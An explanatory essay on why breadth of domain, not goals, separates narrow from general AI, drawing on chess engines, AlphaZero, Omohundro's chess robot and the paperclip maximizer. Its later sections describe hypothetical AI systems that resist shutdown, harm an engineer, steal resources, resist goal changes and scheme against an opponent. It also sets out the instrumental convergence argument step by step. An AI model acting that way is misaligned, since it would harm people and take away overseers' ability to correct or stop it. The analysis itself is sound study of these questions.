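# Narrow and general AI: why breadth of domain, and not the goal, marks the difference

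## What narrow and general mean, and what a domain is

Researchers in artificial intelligence distinguish narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system is competent in one field or a few fixed ones, such as recognising faces or playing chess. A general system, which most writers call an artificial general intelligence or AGI, can learn and act across a very wide variety of fields, including some it was not built for. The distinction is about the breadth of a system's competence, not its goals.

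"Narrow" and "general" describe the breadth of a system's domain, but many people take them to describe its goals. They call a program narrow because it pursues a single goal, and they suppose that a general intelligence must have many goals or choose its own. They make this mistake easily because the best-known narrow programs do have one goal, while humans, the only general intelligence most people have in mind, have many and revise them over a lifetime. The mistake can appear in careful work too. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents on separate scales for the complexity of their goals and the generality of their abilities. Yet when they explain generality, they write that more general agents can set objectives for themselves. Their own scales treat this as a matter of goal complexity, since an agent that generates its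 own goals is at the top of that scale and none of the levels of generality mentions it.

### Domains, goals, breadth and depth

A domain is a class of problems together with the kinds of action available for solving them. Arbital's *Real-world domain*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gives face recognition, chess and driving as examples. Engineers of self-driving cars treat driving as the problem of moving a car safely to its destination by turning, accelerating and braking. A person could also get there by taking a train or calling a friend for a ride, but those actions are outside the domain of driving.

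A goal is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about. A final goal is one the system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps reach a final goal. A final goal is fixed if the system does not revise it.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) gives an everyday example of one goal that leads into many domains. People do millions of different things to feed themselves, and few of those things resemble the problems to which human ancestors were adapted. One person ploughs a field, another drives a lorry, and a third drafts contracts for a salary, each partly in order to eat. They share this final goal, but their instrumental goals are innumerable because every domain a person enters brings intermediate aims of its own. The belief that a general intelligence must have many goals probably comes partly from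 counting the instrumental ones.

Competence has two measures. Breadth is the number and variety of domains in which a system is competent, and depth is how well it performs within a domain. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the same pair, describing them as versatility and proficiency. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", sets out the two measures as a grid that doesn't classify systems by their goals. The rows are levels of depth, defined by comparison with people: a "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches the top tenth, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. The columns are narrow and general. Stockfish, a chess program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are both superhuman and narrow. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, was in the general column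 but at the lowest level for any AI, about equal to an unskilled person at most tasks.

Morris and colleagues define breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so the same system counts as broader when the target is lower.

### The robot driver

One domain contains all the others. Arbital calls it the real-world domain, and in it any action that works is an option.

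A standard self-driving car works within one narrow domain, even though Arbital would call that domain realistic. The car has to compute its answers in real time, using imperfect sensors. Its surroundings change continuously, not in turns as in a board game, and it has to deal with events such as deer wandering into the road and tyres bursting. But it responds to all of these events by steering and changing speed, so its domain stays narrow however well it drives.

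Suppose the robot, with the same job to do, started a hedge fund and used the money to hire a human driver. The car would still arrive and the goal would be the same, but the robot would have chosen from a wider range of actions. The only domain that includes steering, trading securities and hiring staff is the whole of reality, so a robot that could find this solution would be acting in the real-world domain.

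The word "task" tends to hide this. Morris and colleagues describe a narrow system as one for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. "Take the passenger to the airport" specifies only the goal, though it sounds clearly scoped. The engineers make the task narrow when they also specify how to achieve that goal.

Having physical effects is also different from being general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded a vehicle from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, on scales from zero to five. They gave it a four for its power to affect its surroundings, since it moves through physical streets and its actions are hard or impossible to reverse. It got another four for goal complexity, because it must balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic law. It got only a two for generality, because everything it does falls within driving and navigation. They gave ChatGPT-3.5,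 a chatbot that could affect the world only through the people who read its answers, a three for goal complexity and a three for generality. The car therefore had the more complex goal but was the less general of the two. The grades are judgements, not measurements, and a complex goal is not the same as several goals, but there is little reason to dispute the order. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* likewise classes the models that power self-driving cars as intelligent only within their own domain.

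### Bees, beavers and the ability to learn

To hire a driver, the robot would have to learn about money, markets and employment, because nobody builds such knowledge into a car. Most writers on AGI use "general intelligence" to mean this ability to learn, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain by comparing species. A bee builds hives but not dams, and a beaver builds dams but cannot learn to build a hive. A human who watches them can learn to do both. Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence* adds that the human can imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. People also drive cars and do algebra, which are too recent for evolution to have adapted anyone to them. An AGI could likewise learn a tremendous variety of domains, including some "it had no inkling of when it was switched on".

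The comparison does not depend on how many goals the animal has. Worker bees forage, defend the nest and tend larvae, but they are still narrow. A person who cared only about honey could still learn to build dams, and would have a reason to if the hives needed water.

The test of generality, then, is whether a system can learn, and a large stock of existing skills can mislead. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, one of the first essays to use the term AGI, held that a generally intelligent system is marked by its capacity to acquire and improve skills, however few it starts with. Morris and colleagues also require a general system to be able to learn new tasks. If Anyone Builds It's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* illustrates the point with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well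 be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, and what she has learned also helps her avoid rush-hour traffic.

Arbital treats action in the real-world domain as a likely consequence of this ability, since a system that can learn a new domain can learn its actions too. "Likely" seems right, because a system might understand hedge funds well and still have no means of placing a trade.

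This is not a formal definition. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that no mature theory of generality exists and that nobody can yet quantify the range of environments a mind can handle. The number of domains is also partly a matter of convention, since chess and draughts can count as one domain or two, depending on how finely one divides them. We can safely call one system more general than another when its range contains the other's, or when the gap is as large as the one between people and beavers. The comparison is less reliable when each can handle environments the other can't.

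The distinction is rough, but it changes what an engineer can promise. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the designers of a nuclear reactor imagine the events that could happen inside it, such as a valve failing or the core heating up, and arrange for each to end harmlessly. The designers of a narrow program can often do something similar. Nobody can list the possible events in advance for a system that will act in contexts its makers never thought of, so its makers have to specify safety by the consequences of its actions.

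### Where the words come from

The older terms strong and weak AI mark a different distinction from general and narrow AI. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used weak AI for the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind, and strong AI for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally is a mind, with understanding and other mental states. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. When told that a man in a restaurant got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it. The program was very narrow, yet partisans of strong AI claimed that it really understood the stories.

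Searle denied the claim by imagining himself in a locked room, where he follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another. He gives perfect answers to questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. He held that the argument applies to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena, so in his view even a program that could learn every domain would not understand anything.

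The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on the arms races that molecular manufacturing might set off. Gubrud used the term for systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation, from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious or modelled on the brain. The systems he described were extremely broad in ability but carried out other people's purposes, and he expected that a war machine run by computers could "be ordered into action without delay or resistance".

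Gubrud's phrase went unnoticed, and others came up with it independently. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", but Goertzel disliked "strong", partly because Searle had given it another meaning and partly because its natural opposite, "weak", seemed an insulting word for a program like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion. "Narrow" remained in use as the opposite of "general".

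The preface to *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a name for a body of research that had not had one. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, a later overview of the field, describes AGI research as the study of intelligence as a single ability that serves many purposes and is not tied to a small set of problems. Goertzel has reservations about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He keeps it because some systems are still more general than others.

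### Human-level AI and IQ

Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, so many writers use AGI and "human-level AI" interchangeably. Morris and colleagues introduce AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) endorses their view that systems should be both highly capable and highly general, with human abilities as the reference point. This approach is sensible for tracking progress, but it uses one word for both depth and breadth, and a system can have one without the other.

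A mind might learn as wide a range of domains as a person can and do worse in all of them. Evolution gave people specialised equipment for running, throwing and outwitting one another, and a general system built by engineers could lack the equivalent. Voss's project aimed at something like this, with roughly the cognitive level of an animal. He counted a dog as having significant general learning ability, and he left language and abstract thought for later. He also thought that generality reduces depth, so that Deep Blue would not, other things being equal, have become chess champion if its builders had also designed it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness.

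The name AGI also invites confusion with IQ. Psychologists have long observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They attribute this to a common factor, called *g* or general intelligence, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel counts the name's similarity to this term among its strengths, and Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* traces the concept of AGI to *g*. But *g* is used to compare people with one another, while generality in a machine refers to a breadth of ability that nearly all people share and a beaver lacks. Two people thirty IQ points apart can both learn to cook, drive a car and keep accounts. A program trained only on IQ tests might score very high but be unable to do anything else, which would make it a deep but narrow system.

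### Two questions

These definitions rarely mention goals, and those that do leave open where the goals come from. Voss wanted a general system to learn in the service of varied and novel goals, which could be hard-wired, specified from outside or self-generated. OpenAI's charter uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. Autonomy in the usual technical sense is the capacity to work without supervision, and it doesn't require a system to choose its own goals. A car can drive itself to an address that the passenger typed in. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance and generality, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of rival definitions of AGI, credits them with stating that autonomy is not a condition of either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts the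 properties of agents into five dimensions, which include autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions but not breadth of domain.

What a system pursues and where it can act are separate questions, and the answer to one does not settle the other. This holds for any system, real or imagined. The ordinary robotic driver and the robot with the hedge fund both pursue a safe arrival, but the driver can act only on the road, while the robot with the hedge fund can act anywhere.

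## Chess and Go programs: one goal, one domain

A chess program has one of the simplest possible goals and a domain small enough for its programmers to write out in full. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon gave as reasons to begin with chess that the allowed moves and the aim of checkmate are both sharply defined. He only outlined his program, but the strongest chess programs of the next half-century followed much the same plan. The goal and the domain are separate parts of such a program, so it is easy to see which of them makes it narrow.

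### How a chess engine chooses a move

Shannon's program stores a position as 64 numbers, one for each square. An empty square is 0, and White's pieces are numbered from 1 for a pawn to 6 for the king. Black's pieces have negative numbers. Another number records whose turn it is. A move consists of the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to, plus a code for the new piece when a pawn reaches the far side of the board.

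One routine lists every legal move in a position. Another scores the position from White's point of view, with a formula such as

score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, w is for pawn weaknesses, such as a pawn with no neighbours to defend it, and m is for legal moves. The goal appears in the formula only as the king's weight of 200, which Shannon made larger than all the other terms together so that no gain elsewhere could make up for checkmate.

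The score alone is a poor guide, because a queen that has just captured something may be about to be captured itself. The program therefore rates each of its moves by the lowest score the opponent can bring about with a reply, and plays the move with the highest rating. Shannon's example has three moves with three replies to each. The lowest scores after each move are +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the first move. This procedure is called minimax, and a program with more time can use it to look further ahead.

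White has 20 legal first moves in chess, 16 with pawns and four with knights. Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 possible sequences. *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply*, an entry in OEIS, an encyclopaedia of number sequences, gives 8,902 after three single moves, 197,281 after four and 4,865,609 after five. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible whole games, and calculated that a machine examining a million of them a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

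A chess program that could calculate every line of play to the end would determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but it would still play one of the 20 legal first moves. More search improves the choice among these moves but doesn't add new ones. A person who badly wanted to beat a stronger player might study the opponent's old games, or arrange to play late in the evening when the opponent is tired. The program represents each move as a pair of squares, so it cannot represent or score either of these options. Engineers sometimes let an engine resign, but they have to add that option themselves.

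### Deep Blue and the supposed test of intelligence

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in May 1997. The machine too worked by search and scoring. A computer with 30 processors controlled 480 special chess chips. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the others, and the chips searched the last few moves. In its longer searches during the match, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second. A three-minute search covered every line of play to a depth of about 12 single moves and followed forcing lines much further.

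Deep Blue recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on a file with no enemy pawn, instead of using Shannon's short formula. Both the features and the rules of movement were built into the hardware. Each chip generated moves with an eight-by-eight array of logic circuits, which Campbell and colleagues call "effectively a silicon chessboard". The engineers could change the weight of a feature, but they had to make new chips to add a feature.

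Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. A smaller version had also lost 2–0 to the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, which helped convince the team that he would make an excellent consultant. For the rematch, they hired him, played test games against him, designed a new chip and more than doubled the number of chips. The team and the machine had the same goal of beating Kasparov, but the team could pursue it by hiring a grandmaster and building hardware, while the machine could only make chess moves.

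Many people had expected a champion chess program to be far more than this. Shannon noted that skilful chess was generally believed to require thinking, so a machine that played well would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to restrict what they meant by "thinking". In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, went further and suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years (according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*), but it took forty.

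The expectation was reasonable at the time because every known strong player was a person. People learn chess with the same memory, planning and judgement that they use for everything else, so a strong human player is also a general learner. The inference fails for machines because their builders can program them specifically for chess. Shannon partly foresaw this. He advised against modelling the program's strategy on human play, and thought that a computer should rely more on brute calculation than people do, because it is fast and accurate but weak at analysis. John McCarthy later remarked that chess programs have only some of the abilities of human players, and that they depend on the limited number of moves worth following up.

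Deep Blue's victory refuted the idea that strong chess requires general intelligence. People's chess may still be evidence about their intelligence, and a general system might not play chess well. In 1950 Shannon hoped that solving chess would help solve other problems, including translation and the routing of telephone calls. But Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) judged in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the best chess programs could not be adapted to other problems without significant human effort.

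### AlphaGo

After 1997 researchers turned to Go, an East Asian game in which two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A Go position can offer several hundred moves, compared with about 30 in a typical chess position, and counting the stones is a poor way to judge who is ahead. Go programs had stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years, and experts thought it would take at least another decade for them to beat the best human players.

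Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the breakthrough to two techniques. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples promising lines of play instead of examining them all. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to make choices that lead to higher scores. The company DeepMind combined them in AlphaGo, which also learned from millions of positions in tens of thousands of human games, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

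AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee became famous. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, write that it overturned hundreds of years of thinking about Go, and they quote Lee as saying that the move persuaded him AlphaGo was creative. Even if the move was creative, it consisted of putting a stone on an empty point, which the rules had always allowed and which human players would have been very unlikely to choose. It was a great achievement of depth in one domain, but it did not extend AlphaGo's abilities to any other.

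### AlphaZero: one algorithm, three games

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) then described AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

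AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a set of probabilities, **p**, with a number for each possible move. The other, v, is an estimate of the result of the game, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search that simulates many continuations. The search favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that it has not yet tried often. During training the program plays both sides. The training then adjusts the network to reduce the quantity

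(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result z and the estimate v. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match **π**, the probabilities the search produced by looking ahead. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. A better network guides the search to better moves, and the network then trains on those moves.

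DeepMind trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game. Each instance started by playing at random and trained for 700,000 steps on games generated by 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. The chess instance then played Stockfish, which won a leading computer chess championship in 2016, the shogi instance played Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, and the Go instance played AlphaGo Zero.

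| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 9 hours | about 12 hours | about 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result | won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 games | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from better selection of which positions to examine.

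In all three columns, AlphaZero's goal is to maximize the expected result of the game. AlphaGo Zero had estimated the probability of winning, because a game of Go ends in a win or a loss. DeepMind replaced this with the expected result so that draws could count too. The three instances of AlphaZero differ in the boards they take as input and the moves they can make.

The learning algorithm is broader than Deep Blue. To make Deep Blue play shogi, IBM would have had to design new chips and thousands of new features. DeepMind supplied the rules of shogi and a way of encoding its board and moves, and kept the same type of network and nearly all the settings. But each trained program plays only one game. The chess program reads an eight-by-eight board, and each of its 4,672 outputs stands for a chess move, so it can't take a Go position as input or place a stone. In the opening position only 20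 of those moves are legal, and the program sets the probabilities of the other 4,652 to zero.

Learning one game also did not help with another, because every instance started from random parameters. If generality is the ability to learn new domains, the finished players have none, and the algorithm has only a little, because a person must supply the rules and encode the moves before it can start on a new game.

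### Why more board games do not add up to the real world

If engineers repeated the process for a thousand board games and combined the results in one program, it would be more general than AlphaZero's chess instance, because it could play chess and many other games. But each game would add only a closed list of moves, and a thousand such lists would still not include hiring a driver or starting a hedge fund. The real-world domain differs from even a very long collection of games because nobody has listed the actions possible in it.

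Board games also have properties that AlphaZero's method depends on and that most real problems lack. Quanta Magazine points to three: both players can see the whole position, a computer can simulate the game perfectly, and the result is a clear number. AlphaZero relies heavily on perfect simulation because it looks ahead by applying the rules, which describe the game exactly. Chelsea Finn, who was then working on robot arms at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that simulators gave a robot the basic physics but missed the details of touching a surface, so it needed real experience to learn to screw on a bottle cap. Scoring is also harder outside games, because no rule book sets how many points a self-driving car should lose for arriving late or for endangering somebody.

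Researchers have relaxed these conditions, usually one or two at a time. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals at a form of poker in which each player's cards are hidden from the other. IMPALA, which DeepMind released in 2018, learned 57 Atari video games and 30 three-dimensional levels, and practice on one game seemed to make it better at others. This transfer, which AlphaZero lacks, is a step towards breadth. But IMPALA's domains were still games, and it could take only the actions their designers had provided.

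People can sometimes turn a real problem into a game. Foldit, an online game launched in 2008, scores players on the protein structures they fold, and a program could train on the same score. The results may be very valuable, but people must first decide that the problem is worth solving, work out which moves to allow and choose what to score. By the time the program starts, they have reduced an open-ended problem to a domain with fixed actions.

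### Programs that read the rules

General game playing is another way to force breadth. A program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it without help from its programmers. The idea goes back to a 1968 paper by Jacques Pitrat, and *Regular Boardgames* (2017) also mentions METAGAMER, a 1992 program by Barney Pell that could play and even invent simple games resembling chess. The field took its modern form in 2005, when Stanford University's Logic Group started an annual competition. Competing programs often received the rules only 30 to 120 seconds before play, according to *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019), and typically had 5 to 30 seconds for each move. Programmers therefore could not rely on formulas written for one game, such as valuing a chess queen at nine points.

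The organisers wrote the rules in a logical notation called the Game Description Language. According to *Procedural Content Generation for GDL Descriptions of Simplified Boardgames* (2015), a description specifies the players' roles, the initial state, the legal moves, the effect of each move, the conditions that end the game and a goal function, which scores each outcome for each player. The language has no built-in concept of a board, a pack of cards or even addition, so every description has to define what it needs. A program must therefore work out from the rules that a game has a board before it can make use of that fact.

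*Regular Games* (2025) describes general game playing as a concrete form of AGI dedicated to games. The comparison is fair because these programs could take up a domain that nobody had prepared them for, which neither Deep Blue nor a trained instance of AlphaZero can do. But this breadth limited how well they played. Silver and colleagues called general game players "comparatively weak" in 2018. Even chess was a problem, because a program has to make logical deductions from the game's description to find the legal moves. *Ludii* (2019), which presents a rival system for describing games, says that the amount of computation required made chess unplayable in Stanford's language. AlphaZero played much better, but it needed hours or days of training for each game, while the competition allowed a minute or two.

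The language also limited breadth. Its original form covers only finite, turn-based games with no chance and no hidden information, which excludes backgammon and poker. Later extensions added games with hidden information, but a program that could play every game in the extended language would still only be able to play games.

A general game-playing program receives a new goal with each game description. It might have to checkmate a king in one game, capture the most pieces in another, and get three in a row in a third. Each description also brings new positions and legal moves, so the program could be broader than Deep Blue because of these or because it has far more goals. To find out which matters, we can change the goal and keep the legal moves the same.

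### Losing on purpose

The goal function is a separate part of a game description, so one can easily rewrite chess to reward the player who gets checkmated. In a footnote, Shannon mentions strategies that help the opponent and gives the shortest example, in which White advances two pawns on the king's side and Black's queen delivers mate on the second move. Losing like this is easy when the opponent wants to win, but if both players want to lose, each has to force the other to deliver checkmate, which may require looking many moves ahead.

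An engine needs little change to play to lose. In Shannon's program, the change is roughly to reverse the sign of the score. With AlphaZero, engineers could swap the values for a win (+1) and a loss (−1) and run the training again. The new network would play very differently, but it would take the same board as input and have the same 4,672 outputs. The engineers could also keep both networks and add a switch between them, which would give the engine two opposite goals, and then add a third network trained to finish the game with as many pawns as possible.

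The engine would be just as narrow with all three goals, because it could still only represent chess positions and move chess pieces. In the opening position it would choose among the same 20 moves whichever goal was active. A person who wanted to lose could also stay at home and forfeit the game, but the engine could not do this under any goal, because it is not a move on the board.

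## The same goal given to a general system: the chess machine and the paperclip maximizer

The opposite change is to keep the goal and widen the domain. Writers on AI have mostly explored this in thought experiments about machines with simple goals, such as winning a board game or making paperclips.

### A telephone call at night

In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's goal was to reach a winning position, and it could pursue that goal only by placing stones. A call to Lee's hotel room at three in the morning would probably have made him play worse the next day, which would have served that goal. But AlphaGo could not have made the call or considered it, because it represented Lee's replies only as stones on the board and had no representation of the person choosing them.

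Given the same goal, a system that could learn any subject might find the call by working backwards from a win, one cause at a time.

| What the system works out | Domain it has to understand |
|---|---|
| It is more likely to win if its opponent makes weaker moves | Go |
| A person chooses those moves, and tired people choose worse | Human psychology |
| People are tired after a broken night | Sleep |
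| A ringing telephone wakes people, and they usually answer it | Everyday habits |
| Dialling the hotel can make the telephone in Lee's room ring | Telephones and hotels |
| Some internet services will place a call for a fee | Software and payments |

The plan needs all of these links. A system that modelled telephones in full but not sleep would have no reason to phone anyone at night. If DeepMind had added a dialling command to AlphaGo's moves, the program still could not have determined what the command was for, because its simulations contained only board positions.

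A real chess match offers many more options of this kind. A player can annoy the opponent, offer them money to lose, drug their coffee, bribe the referee, move a piece while nobody is looking, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A player can also make a legal but slightly inferior move that is likely to confuse this particular opponent, though choosing it well takes some psychology. Shannon's program would reject that move because minimax assumes that the opponent will find the best reply.

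A general system might also find the telephone call and decide against it. AlphaGo won the match without that help, and the organisers could have disqualified it if they had traced such a call. A wider domain gives the system more options, but it still compares them by the same goal.

### Omohundro's chess machine

The telephone call is a plan for one match. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his March 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) considered how a chess-playing robot would behave over a longer period. He argued that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he specified the robot's goal as winning as many games as possible against good players.

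The rest follows from simple arithmetic. The number of games the robot can expect to win is roughly the number it plays multiplied by its average chance of winning. Anything that raises either number is useful to it, and so can become an instrumental goal:

- **Continued operation.** An unplugged robot plays no more games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. If one engineer keeps trying, it has a reason to stop that engineer permanently, since its goal gives no negative weight to murder.
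- **Computing power and money.** More computation produces better moves, and money pays for chess books and tutors. The robot could get both by breaking into computers and robbing banks.
- **Better algorithms.** The robot pays once to improve its search and benefits in every later game.
- **An unchanged goal.** If somebody tried to make it value draughts as well, the robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. (Whether a general mind would really keep its goal is a matter of dispute.)

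IBM's engineers improved Deep Blue by hiring a grandmaster, designing a new chip and adding processors. Omohundro's chess robot would do such things for itself, so it would need to learn about employment, banking and computer engineering, yet it would still have only one final goal.

The publisher of Omohundro's 2014 journal paper on the subject promoted it with a press release about chess robots and judgment day, and it became the journal's most downloaded paper (Omohundro, *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest*, 2014). In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro summarized the argument by saying that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to his friends, but very smart adults kept arguing against it.

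Some of those adults may have had ordinary chess programs in mind. The sentence gives a reason for staying on, but a machine can act only on a reason it can represent. AlphaZero also plays no chess when it is off, but it does nothing to stay on because it has no representation of its power supply. In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro limited his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems and defined an intelligent system as one that pursues its goal by taking actions in the world. "Powerful" therefore has to include breadth, since a chess engine a thousand times stronger than AlphaZero would still do nothing to protect its power supply.

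### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known example of a general system with a trivial goal comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Deep Blue does not qualify, he writes, because it is smart only "within one narrow domain". This definition requires generality but leaves the goal open. Bostrom thought it perfectly possible that a superintelligence's only goal would be to make as many paperclips as it could. Such a system might turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

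Paperclip factories have machines that turn wire into paperclips. Making paperclips is, loosely, the goal of such a machine, but it can only cut and bend the wire that people feed it, and it stops when the wire runs out. A general system with the same goal could look for more wire. It might have to learn metallurgy to make the wire, geology to find the ore, and finance or warfare to acquire the mine.

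Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines the value of a possible future as the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A clip that lasts a century is worth a hundred that last a year, so the system has a reason to learn how to prevent rust as well as how to shape wire. The billionth clip is worth as much as the first, so the system always has a reason to make more. It only has to prefer, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips, so it does not need to be a perfect planner.

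Bostrom (2012) later stated the general claims behind the example in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any final goal could in principle be combined with almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows for some exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

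The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and one that wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could both do more with extra time, energy and computers. This thesis also has exceptions, since an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need to become more intelligent, and thinking uses resources. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

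### Who thought of it, and what it was meant to show

Many people credit Bostrom with the paperclip example, but in a podcast conversation transcribed as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), Yudkowsky said that as far as he knew he was the first to say "paperclips", though it could still have been Bostrom. The earliest known message about paperclips is one Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. Bostrom's paper was for a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July of that year, but he must have written it some time before then, so the dates do not show who had the idea first. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message that he remembered sending.

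Bostrom and Yudkowsky also used the example to make different points. In Bostrom's paper, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake when they design the goal system, and the machine pursues the goal they gave it. Yudkowsky told Harris that nobody at a serious laboratory would be foolish enough to ask for paperclips. He worried that the makers would try to give a system a worthwhile goal and fail, because it is technically difficult to get any particular goal into a machine and keep it there. The system would end up with a random goal that happened to be best satisfied by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, was renamed so that readers would not take the example in Bostrom's sense. The entry calls Bostrom's kind of error an outer alignment failure, in which people specify the wrong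 goal. It calls Yudkowsky's kind an inner alignment failure, in which the system learns a different goal from the one people specified.

This matters a lot to an engineer who wants to prevent the outcome, but it doesn't change the relation between goal and breadth, because both versions describe a system with a single goal and an enormous range of abilities.

### The argument in steps

The chess machine and the paperclip maximizer rest on the same argument:

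1. The system's goal concerns the actual world, such as the result of a particular match.
2. Events in many domains affect whether the goal is achieved.
3. The system can learn about those domains.
4. It has some channel through which it can influence those events.
5. It searches widely for plans and carries out the one that it expects to serve its goal best.
6. So if the best plan lies outside the domain its makers had in mind, the system will carry it out anyway.
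7. Staying in operation and acquiring resources improve a great many plans, so the system will often pursue them as instrumental goals.

No step requires a second final goal. Step 2 is true of almost anything that happens outside an abstract game. Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 are conditions on the system, and the argument fails if the system doesn't meet all of them.

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers defined, so no amount of computing power would let it look for strategies outside that space. This is right about chess engines. An engine maximizes a number attached to positions in an abstract game, and facts about the actual world, such as the opponent's lack of sleep, do not change which positions are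 won. The post grants that a program able to search beyond the game could be expected to find Omohundro's tactics, but says that assuming such a program begs the question. Omohundro's robot is such a program by definition, so the objection limits his conclusion to general systems and does not refute it.

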